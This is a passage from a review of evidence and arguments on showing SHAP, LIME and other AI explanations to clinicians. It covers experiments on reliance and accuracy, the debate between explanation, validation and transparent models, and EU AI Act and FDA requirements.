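Not all studies found the increase in acceptance seen in the blood-order experiment. Rago and colleagues describe earlier research in which British general practitioners saw QCancer's predictions. The doctors' inclination to refer a patient changed 26% of the time, but their decision changed only 3% of the time. The changed decisions were more consistent with clinical guidelines. In a follow-up, Pálfi and colleagues added a chart of each feature's weight, calculated from the model's regression coefficients, and found no improvement in trust or in the doctors' use of the advice.

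Nagendran and colleagues tested intensive care doctors who were making prescribing decisions. According to Rago and colleagues, showing feature attributions had no benefit over showing the recommendation alone. How useful the doctors said the explanation was also didn't correlate with how much it influenced them. A survey in which doctors praise a SHAP plot is therefore weak evidence that the plot will affect their decisions.

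Averages can also hide large differences between clinicians. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. They first worked alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the training data. The average weight of advice was 0.65 without the explanation and 0.71 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.58). But with explanations, one participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

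The study had ten participants, so it could have missed a modest average effect. Nicolson and colleagues also compared the stages as if each had different participants, which usually makes a difference between repeated measurements harder to detect. The individual changes are still large enough to matter. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations.

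### Accuracy of decisions

In the ultrasound study, the participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not significant (p = 0.6), so most of the measured benefit came from the prediction. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by adopting its estimates outright. That is only because the model was much better than they were at an unfamiliar task, as clinicians normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

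Explanations can also coincide with worse decisions. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists and oncologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked first without help, then with four versions of an AI system, each for ten images. The AI was 81% accurate on its test data.

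| What the AI showed | Clinicians' accuracy compared with diagnosis only | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% (reference) | |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | +0.5 points | 0.835 |
| The same, with the tumour's location | −7.3 points | 0.005 |
| The same, with two levels of confidence in the location | −6.8 points | 0.009 |

All four versions were better than no AI, and self-reported trust did not differ significantly between them. Clinicians took longer and reported less understanding with the most detailed version than with the diagnosis alone.

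The 7-point fall amounts to about 20 of the 280 decisions made with each version. The explanations may not have caused it, because every clinician saw the versions in the same order, from the simplest to the most detailed. Tiredness or harder images later on could have had the same effect. The explanations were probabilities and tumour locations, so the study provides little evidence about SHAP. It is most useful to SHAP research for showing that trust can stay the same while accuracy changes, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the fall.

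### When the model is wrong

An explanation is most valuable if it helps a doctor reject bad advice. Over-reliance means following a model when one's own judgement was better. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises the clinical research as showing that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to advice, but do not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

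Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured this directly with 257 medical students in China (*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, 2025). Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, dividing 100 percentage points among the options. Students earned more for putting a high probability on the correct drug, so they had a reason to report their real beliefs. After each answer, they saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o and could revise their answer. Half the students also saw a written explanation from GPT-4o, which was right on 73.4% of the questions in the full test bank. The table shows the average probability students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

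| Situation | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |
| AI wrong, student's first choice right | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 points |

The explanations made the advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Another version of the paper reports effects of +4.3 and −4.6 points, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern is the same. Much of the harm came from the recommendation itself. Even without an explanation, students whose first choice was right ended up giving that choice an average probability of only 36% when the AI disagreed.

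Overall the explanations helped, because the AI was usually right. When its advice is right 73% of the time, the average gain is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about 3.3 points. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve the average for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. But this average counts all mistakes equally, and in medicine one missed poisoning may matter more than many slightly better choices of antibiotic.

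Stating the AI's uncertainty did not prevent the harm. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points if the advice came with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, and by 3.1 points if it named a single drug. Given the reported standard errors, the difference between these two drops could be due to chance, so Khanna and colleagues' conclusion that probabilities make the problem worse is too strong. Students who saw a single wrong recommendation were also less accurate to begin with (10.4% against 18.2%), which left less room for an explanation to lower their accuracy.

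The size of the effect may not carry over to SHAP, because GPT-4o's explanations were fluent medical arguments that could persuade a doctor, and a SHAP plot contains no argument. But a SHAP plot also has no built-in warning of a wrong prediction, so a doctor would have to notice from the individual features that something was missing or implausible.

Clinical experience may protect doctors from bad AI advice. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation for an AI that diagnoses skin disease, with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. DHInsights reports that written explanations from a language model improved the public's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with these explanations and by 14.6% with the AI's answer alone. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the physicians'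 accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, and that resistance to such advice increased with clinical experience. Results from medical students may therefore overstate the danger for experienced doctors, at least on familiar tasks.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA*, gave 457 hospital clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians were 73.0% accurate when they worked alone. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, but this difference was not significant.

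Those explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays, which highlight areas of the image but don't show why those areas mattered. One of the biased models favoured a pneumonia diagnosis for patients aged 80 or over. A SHAP plot with "age" as the longest bar might have made that fault easier to notice, but the researchers did not test one. The doctor would still have to realise that the model gave age too much weight, which is difficult because age is a legitimate risk factor for pneumonia.

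Other experiments also found more reliance on wrong advice. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant selection in which clinicians made worse treatment decisions when explanations accompanied incorrect predictions. Haas and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists were more accurate overall with heatmaps but overruled the model's mistakes less often. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that text explanations caused significant over-reliance, which combining them with heatmaps reduced. The effect also depended on how much correct information the explanation contained, so adding just any plot would not necessarily help.

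### Conflicting explanations

LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same patient. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian critical care about how they would react to such disagreement. The algorithm they discussed warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For one patient, the leading factor from one explanation method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the factors from the other method did. For a second patient, both methods identified the vital sign but ranked it differently.

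The clinicians were not very concerned about the conflict as long as the alert was accurate. They said they would examine the patient anyway, and several noted that different evidence can lead to the same conclusion. Six indicated that they cared more about an accurate prediction than an accurate explanation. Explanations seemed more useful to them for junior staff, for complicated patients and for a new tool they had not yet seen work reliably.

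This response makes sense for an alert whose only purpose is to bring someone to the bedside, because the disagreement matters little if both explanations lead to the same examination. It would matter more if one plot highlighted low blood pressure, the other highlighted an infection, and the doctor used one of them to choose a treatment. Three of the 14, however, warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said that information out of context could make a decision less certain.

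The scenarios also left out the most difficult case, in which a clinician on the ward doesn't yet know whether an alert is accurate. The model was right about both patients. On the ward, a conflict between explanations might be a useful reason to doubt the prediction, or it might lead someone to dismiss a correct one. Interviews can't show which is more common, because clinicians are reporting what they expect to do, and the intensive care doctors in the prescribing study were poor judges of how much explanations influenced them.

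### A risk tool in daily use

Most of these studies used prototypes or invented cases, but Thai (2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians who had used a machine-learning model, CARES-ML, in Singapore General Hospital's preoperative assessment clinic. The hospital has used the model, which is embedded in its patient records, since 2023. It predicts death within 30 days of surgery and intensive care stays of more than 24 hours.

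The users thought the tool promising for ambiguous cases but of limited value in routine ones. Its general risk estimates added little to their own judgement, and the hospital had not made clear what they should do in response. They trusted the tool less because its inputs were opaque and there was limited evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. Other problems were a fragmented interface, uneven training and uncertainty about who was responsible for acting on the result.

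SHAP plots would address only part of this. If users don't know which data the model receives, a list of its features and their sources may help more than attributions for each patient. A nurse also can't learn from attributions who should act on a high risk, and they don't provide the missing evidence about outcomes. The interviews suggest that experienced users want to know what goes into a model, even if they already routinely use a validated tool.

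### No trial of SHAP or LIME in real care

No published trial in routine care appears to have isolated the effect of SHAP or LIME on clinicians' decisions or patients' outcomes. The experiments above used vignettes, stored images or exam questions, and those that measured accuracy used explanations other than SHAP or LIME. The blood-order experiment comes closest because it tested SHAP on practising doctors, but it measured acceptance rather than accuracy.

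Researchers who publish models with SHAP explanations often do not study how clinicians respond to them. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 heart studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals. *Development and external evaluation of an interpretable machine-learning model* presents a model that predicts organ failure in acute pancreatitis, with an app that explains each patient's risk. Four clinicians gave informal feedback on the app, but the researchers recorded no clinical decisions. In *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, the researchers say that they did not evaluate how clinicians understand or use the SHAP output, and that untrained readers can misinterpret it.

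To isolate the effect of attributions on clinicians' decisions, a trial would have to give two groups of wards the same predictions and show attributions to only one. If it compared wards using a model and its SHAP plots with wards using neither, any benefit could come from the predictions. The trial would also have to record decisions separately for patients the model got right and patients it got wrong, since attributions may improve decisions for one set of patients and worsen them for the other.

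Such a trial would need about 3,500 decisions in each group to have the usual 80% power to detect a rise in correct decisions from 70% to 73%, which is similar to the average gain from explanations in the experiment with medical students. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

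## The arguments over using attributions in clinical decisions

No trial in routine care has settled whether doctors should see attributions, so researchers argue from indirect evidence. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote compares three responses to medical models that people can't understand. The most common is to explain them, for example with SHAP. The second, called reliabilism, is to trust a model because tests show that it works. The third is to use models that people can understand directly.

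### The case for attributions

The argument for showing attributions to doctors is that doctors must be able to contest a model's advice, that attributions show what the model based its advice on, and that knowing this helps doctors catch the model's errors.

The first premise has wide support, because the doctor remains responsible for the decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes three problems that are said to arise when doctors can't see how a model reached its output: they can't justify accepting it, can't tell whether bias has affected it, and can't rationally resolve a disagreement with it. For example, if a kidney specialist expects a risk of about 20% and the model predicts 50% with no explanation, the specialist can only defer to the model or ignore it.

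However, doctors may be able to contest a model's advice without knowing how the model calculated it. Hatherley and colleagues accept that information about the model's reliability can help a doctor justify following or overriding its advice as well. Doctors also need their hospital's support. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted guidance on how to act on a model's output more than they wanted technical detail, and they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with its errors.

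*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether attributions show what the model used depends partly on the data. A pixel in a scan means nothing on its own. If an explanation highlights the kidney, a doctor can't tell whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. But each feature in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so Cinà and colleagues think that seeing body mass index and glucose singled out may be enough for a doctor to judge whether the prediction is sensible.

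A doctor knows what glucose is, but its attribution is harder to interpret. The impossibility theorems show that two models can give glucose the same attribution even if they respond to a change in glucose in opposite ways.

The third premise, that attributions help doctors catch errors, is the most important and the least certain. Cinà and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees that the model treated some worrying laboratory results as harmless, and so has good reason to distrust the prediction for this patient. The best experimental support that Hatherley and colleagues cite is a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the model's prediction alone. Experts with explanations were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

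The third premise predicts this result, but the result comes from images, where Cinà and colleagues consider individual explanations least informative, so it supports SHAP plots of patient records only indirectly. Other experiments with clinicians and medical students, described in the previous section, found that explanations could make wrong advice more persuasive.

Some errors that attributions expose are also visible without them. If someone types an eGFR of 6 instead of 60, a SHAP plot will show a huge bar for eGFR, but a plain list of the patient's values would reveal the same mistake. Neither would help if the model lacks a crucial fact, such as a cancer diagnosis made that morning, unless the doctor notices that it is missing.

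### Must an explanation match the model?

Many critics object that a post hoc explanation only approximates what the model does. Hatherley and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. On this view, every post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold" because they offer a rationalisation that satisfies users without improving their understanding.

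Rudin's argument works against a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but it is less convincing against a limited statement about one patient. In the toy kidney model, the statement that deleting albuminuria lowers the patient's predicted risk from 50% to 20% is completely true, even though it is much simpler than the model.

A SHAP plot, by contrast, leaves out how features interact. With a healthy person as the baseline, it attributes 25 percentage points of this patient's risk to low eGFR and 20 to albuminuria. A second model that always added 25 points for low eGFR and 20 for albuminuria would make the same prediction for this patient and have the same plot. But deleting albuminuria would lower the risk to 30% in the second model and to 20% in the first. The attributions are correct for both models, although only the first contains an interaction. Carriero and colleagues find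 this omission especially worrying because such complex patterns are the reason for using a complex model.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's calculation. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorems, which concern only the worst case.

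The comparison with human experts is weaker than it looks, because a doctor can ask a colleague why they discounted a test result and what would change their mind, but can't question a printed SHAP plot. Hatherley and colleagues ask why post hoc explanations should meet a higher standard than human ones, which can also be biased and cause overconfidence. Cinà and colleagues also defend explanations, but they supply one possible reason. Hospitals can adopt an AI system quickly and widely, so a single fault can affect many more patients than one doctor's mistaken reasoning.

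Hatherley and colleagues also suggest ways to make doctors less likely to accept a prediction uncritically. Software could make doctors record their own judgement first, impose a 30-second wait, or show several explanations instead of one. They would add what other philosophers call institutional explanations, which cover how the developers designed the system, tried to avoid bias and worked with its users. These proposals are sensible, but most would work equally well without SHAP or LIME. A study that introduced these measures together with attributions would need to test each one separately to find out which helped.

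### Explanations for developers and auditors

Some defenders value explanations mainly as a tool for the people who build and check models. Cinà and colleagues argue that developers could use them to discard clinically implausible models before an expensive trial. Trial researchers could use them to choose which patient characteristics to balance between groups. Doctors could report odd explanations of individual predictions, which might reveal a fault that affects many patients.

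Even a prominent critic accepts part of this argument. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health, warned in a 2020 talk that explanations can make doctors overconfident. But according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on the talk, *Trust and accuracy*, she wanted transparency so that models could be audited aggressively, including for bias against vulnerable groups.

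Developers are better placed than doctors to use attributions because they have time to follow them up. If age has a surprising attribution, a developer can examine how the hospital selected its patients, change the age in thousands of records, and check calibration among older patients. A doctor who has ten minutes with a patient can't do these checks. In the operating-room example described earlier, researchers used the plots to decide where to look and could then check the cause in the hospital's records.

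Discarding models that look implausible is riskier. Under the check that Zhang and colleagues propose, a model fails if its main explanations depend mostly on features with no plausible mechanism. The simulated kidney model might well fail because it relied most on insulin, even though it was well calibrated for the hospital patients it was meant for.

### False reassurance

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam distinguish explaining a model in general from explaining one prediction. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can be useful for the first purpose but not the second. Too often, users can't tell whether the explanation for an individual patient is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. Hatherley and colleagues, drawing on the same article and other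 critics, add that knowing how a model reached its output doesn't show that anyone ought to believe it.

A plausible explanation may be only weak evidence that a model's classification is right. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model classifies 80% of patients correctly, and that its SHAP plots look plausible to the doctor for 90% of the patients the model gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. A plausible plot then raises the chance that the classification is right from 80% to only 82%. An implausible plot lowers it to 67%, so a doctor who rejected every classification with an implausible plot would usually be rejecting a correct one. To help much, the plots would have to look clearly different when the model is wrong.

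In many cases the attributions can't look different, because they don't depend on what later happens to the patient. If the toy model is well calibrated, half the patients with low eGFR and albuminuria will develop kidney failure, but all these patients have the same predicted risk and attributions.

Critics also cite evidence that people find empty explanations reassuring. Hatherley and colleagues describe one study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models, and another in which people reported similar levels of trust whether the explanations were genuine or had no useful content. The first study tested heatmaps for images, so it doesn't show that SHAP would do the same for a table of patient data. SHAP attributions for an untrained model would usually look arbitrary to a specialist, but they might still look convincing if most of the features were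 well-known risk factors, since some would rank highest by chance.

### Validation as a basis for trust

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025; *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, January 2026 volume) takes the critics' argument further by basing trust in a model on validation and impact studies instead of explanations. Impact studies examine whether using the model improves decisions. A model can pass validation and still have no impact, for example if it only confirms what doctors already know.

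The article objects to explanations mainly because people find it hard not to read them as causal. A doctor may then trust a poor model because its explanation confirms a belief, or dismiss a good model because its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge. A doctor could easily make the second error with the simulated kidney model.

Other researchers had already defended similar views. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that a model's reliability can justify trust even if people can't follow its calculations. *OASIS +*, which presents a model of deaths in hospital, proposes holding models to the same standard as medicines, since doctors already prescribe some effective drugs without knowing how they work. By that standard, hospitals should adopt a model if a randomised trial shows that patients do better when doctors see its results.

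Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison with drugs. They argue that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because users of complex equipment need to understand how it can fail. This is a good argument for training, but radiographers learn how the machine fails in general, without a separate explanation for every image. A stronger reason to distinguish models from drugs is that a model can become less reliable when its input data change, such as when a hospital starts using a new laboratory test. Models would therefore need regular monitoring even after a successful trial.

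They also object that trials are slow and expensive, often exclude the kinds of patients doctors actually treat, and can soon be out of date. These objections are true, but they don't support attributions, which have even less trial evidence behind them. Cinà and colleagues themselves say that explanations can't replace validation. Their better argument is that hospitals can both validate a model thoroughly and explain it. Those who would rely on validation alone can reply that an added explanation can do harm by misleading doctors. The disagreement is then about whether explanations do more good than harm, which only studies of how they affect doctors' decisions can settle.

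### When should a doctor override the model?

The most serious problem with relying on validation is that doctors can't tell from average accuracy when to override the model. Suppose a well-calibrated model predicts a low risk of kidney failure for a patient with an amputated leg. Laboratories usually calculate eGFR from creatinine, which comes mostly from muscle, so losing muscle can make the kidneys look healthier than they are. The model's results in thousands of other patients don't show whether this prediction is too low. If eGFR had a large negative attribution, the doctor could see that the prediction depends heavily on a value that is probably misleading.

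This seems to be the best case for showing attributions to doctors. A list of the patient's values would also include eGFR, but if the model has 60 features, the doctor needs to know which doubtful values matter to the prediction. Even here, the attribution only gives the doctor a reason to check the value. To find out how much the prediction should change, the doctor could measure kidney function with a test that doesn't depend on muscle and rerun the model with the result.

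Researchers can make validation more specific by checking calibration in subgroups, but the subgroups quickly become too small. Estimating a risk of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 250 patients, and few hospitals have records of that many amputees with kidney disease, for example.

Ghassemi would instead tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs. Such a warning would address the doctor's problem more directly than an attribution, but it is hard to automate. Cinà and colleagues cite earlier research finding that, in tabular medical data, a model's own uncertainty estimates don't reliably identify patients unlike those it was trained on. A written list of known weak points, such as amputation in models that use creatinine, would be less complete but easier to provide.

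### Models that are transparent by design

Rudin proposes using models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes. With a short scoring system or a small decision tree, the doctor sees the actual rule. Nobody has to rely on a surrogate that might fit poorly or choose reference data, and anyone can work out how a different value would change the prediction.

This position is attractive if readable models predict as well as black boxes, and they sometimes do. Cinà and colleagues cite Letham and colleagues' stroke-risk model, which matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to interpret as the scores doctors already use. The logistic regressions described earlier, for the Tawam Hospital patients and for patients starting renal replacement therapy, also suggest that readable models can match black boxes.

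There are exceptions, such as the Dutch breast cancer data, where XGBoost ranked patients better than Cox regression did. Developers can't know in advance whether a black box will perform better, so they should always compare it with a well-built transparent model. Zhang and colleagues recommend such a comparison but accept post hoc explanations if researchers also test their stability, report them transparently and validate them clinically.

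A transparent model might be worth using even if it is less accurate. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2024) points out that predictions benefit patients only through what doctors and patients do with them. Suppose a black box would improve 10 of every 100 decisions if doctors always followed it, and a transparent model would improve 8. If doctors follow the black box 50% of the time and the transparent model 80% of the time, the black box improves 5 decisions and the transparent model improves 6.4. This result depends on invented rates of use, so the argument needs evidence that doctors use transparent models more, or use them better.

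Some evidence suggests that seeing how a model works may not help people find its mistakes. In a 2020 talk, Ghassemi described *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a study in which people were less likely to notice a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula. The participants were estimating apartment prices, so doctors might behave differently with patients.

Readers can also mistake a transparent model's coefficients for causal effects, as in the PREDICT formula, where blood pressure drugs appear harmful. A transparent model doesn't need a separate explanation that might misrepresent it, but its predictions still aren't advice about treatment.

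The line between transparent and opaque models is also unclear. Carriero and colleagues call the distinction between simple and complex models subjective. Most doctors could follow a decision tree with four questions. The revised Cox model of falls in Scotland has 129 parameters, and although all of them can be printed, few doctors could use them to work out why a particular patient's risk was high, so they might want a SHAP plot of the model.

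### What laws and guidelines require

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act, the US rules on clinical decision support and the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline do not require SHAP or LIME.

Article 13, the AI Act's main transparency rule, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret their output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). It calls for "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" but doesn't specify how to achieve it. Article 14, on human oversight, mentions interpretation tools that people overseeing a system can use, but doesn't name any.

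These rules don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. The rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. A clinical risk model usually falls into the second group if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

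The details may still change, because the amending regulation allows the European Commission to limit individual requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management. Developers therefore have no complete set of standards for judging how much transparency is enough.

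Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare, but not medical risk models in general. A patient whose doctor uses an ordinary kidney risk calculator would therefore usually have no right to an explanation under this article.

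Where the right applies, the deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital could perhaps do this by saying that the model placed the patient in a low-priority group and that a nurse reviewed the result, and by naming the decisive symptoms and measurements. Attributions might help the hospital write this explanation, but a SHAP plot alone would not describe the nurse's role.

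The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists the postponed requirements as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before December 2027. AlgoSoc also notes that Article 86 matters only where EU data protection law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The data protection right mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, which excludes most cases where a doctor makes the final decision.

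A 2016 amendment to US federal law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on how it interprets this condition, and revised the guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version recommends a plain-language description of how the algorithm works, with information about its data and validation. A developer could include attributions in that description, but a SHAP plot alone would not be enough because it contains no information about validation. If software doesn't qualify for the exemption, the FDA can regulate it as a device.

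TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline, so it has no direct authority over what a hospital shows its doctors. It lists details that researchers should report, such as how they built the model and how well it performed, and they can follow it without calculating any attributions. Zhang and colleagues observe that TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, a companion tool for assessing bias, focus on complete methods and risk of bias, not on how to interpret a model. They propose additional checks, including repeating the SHAP analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples.
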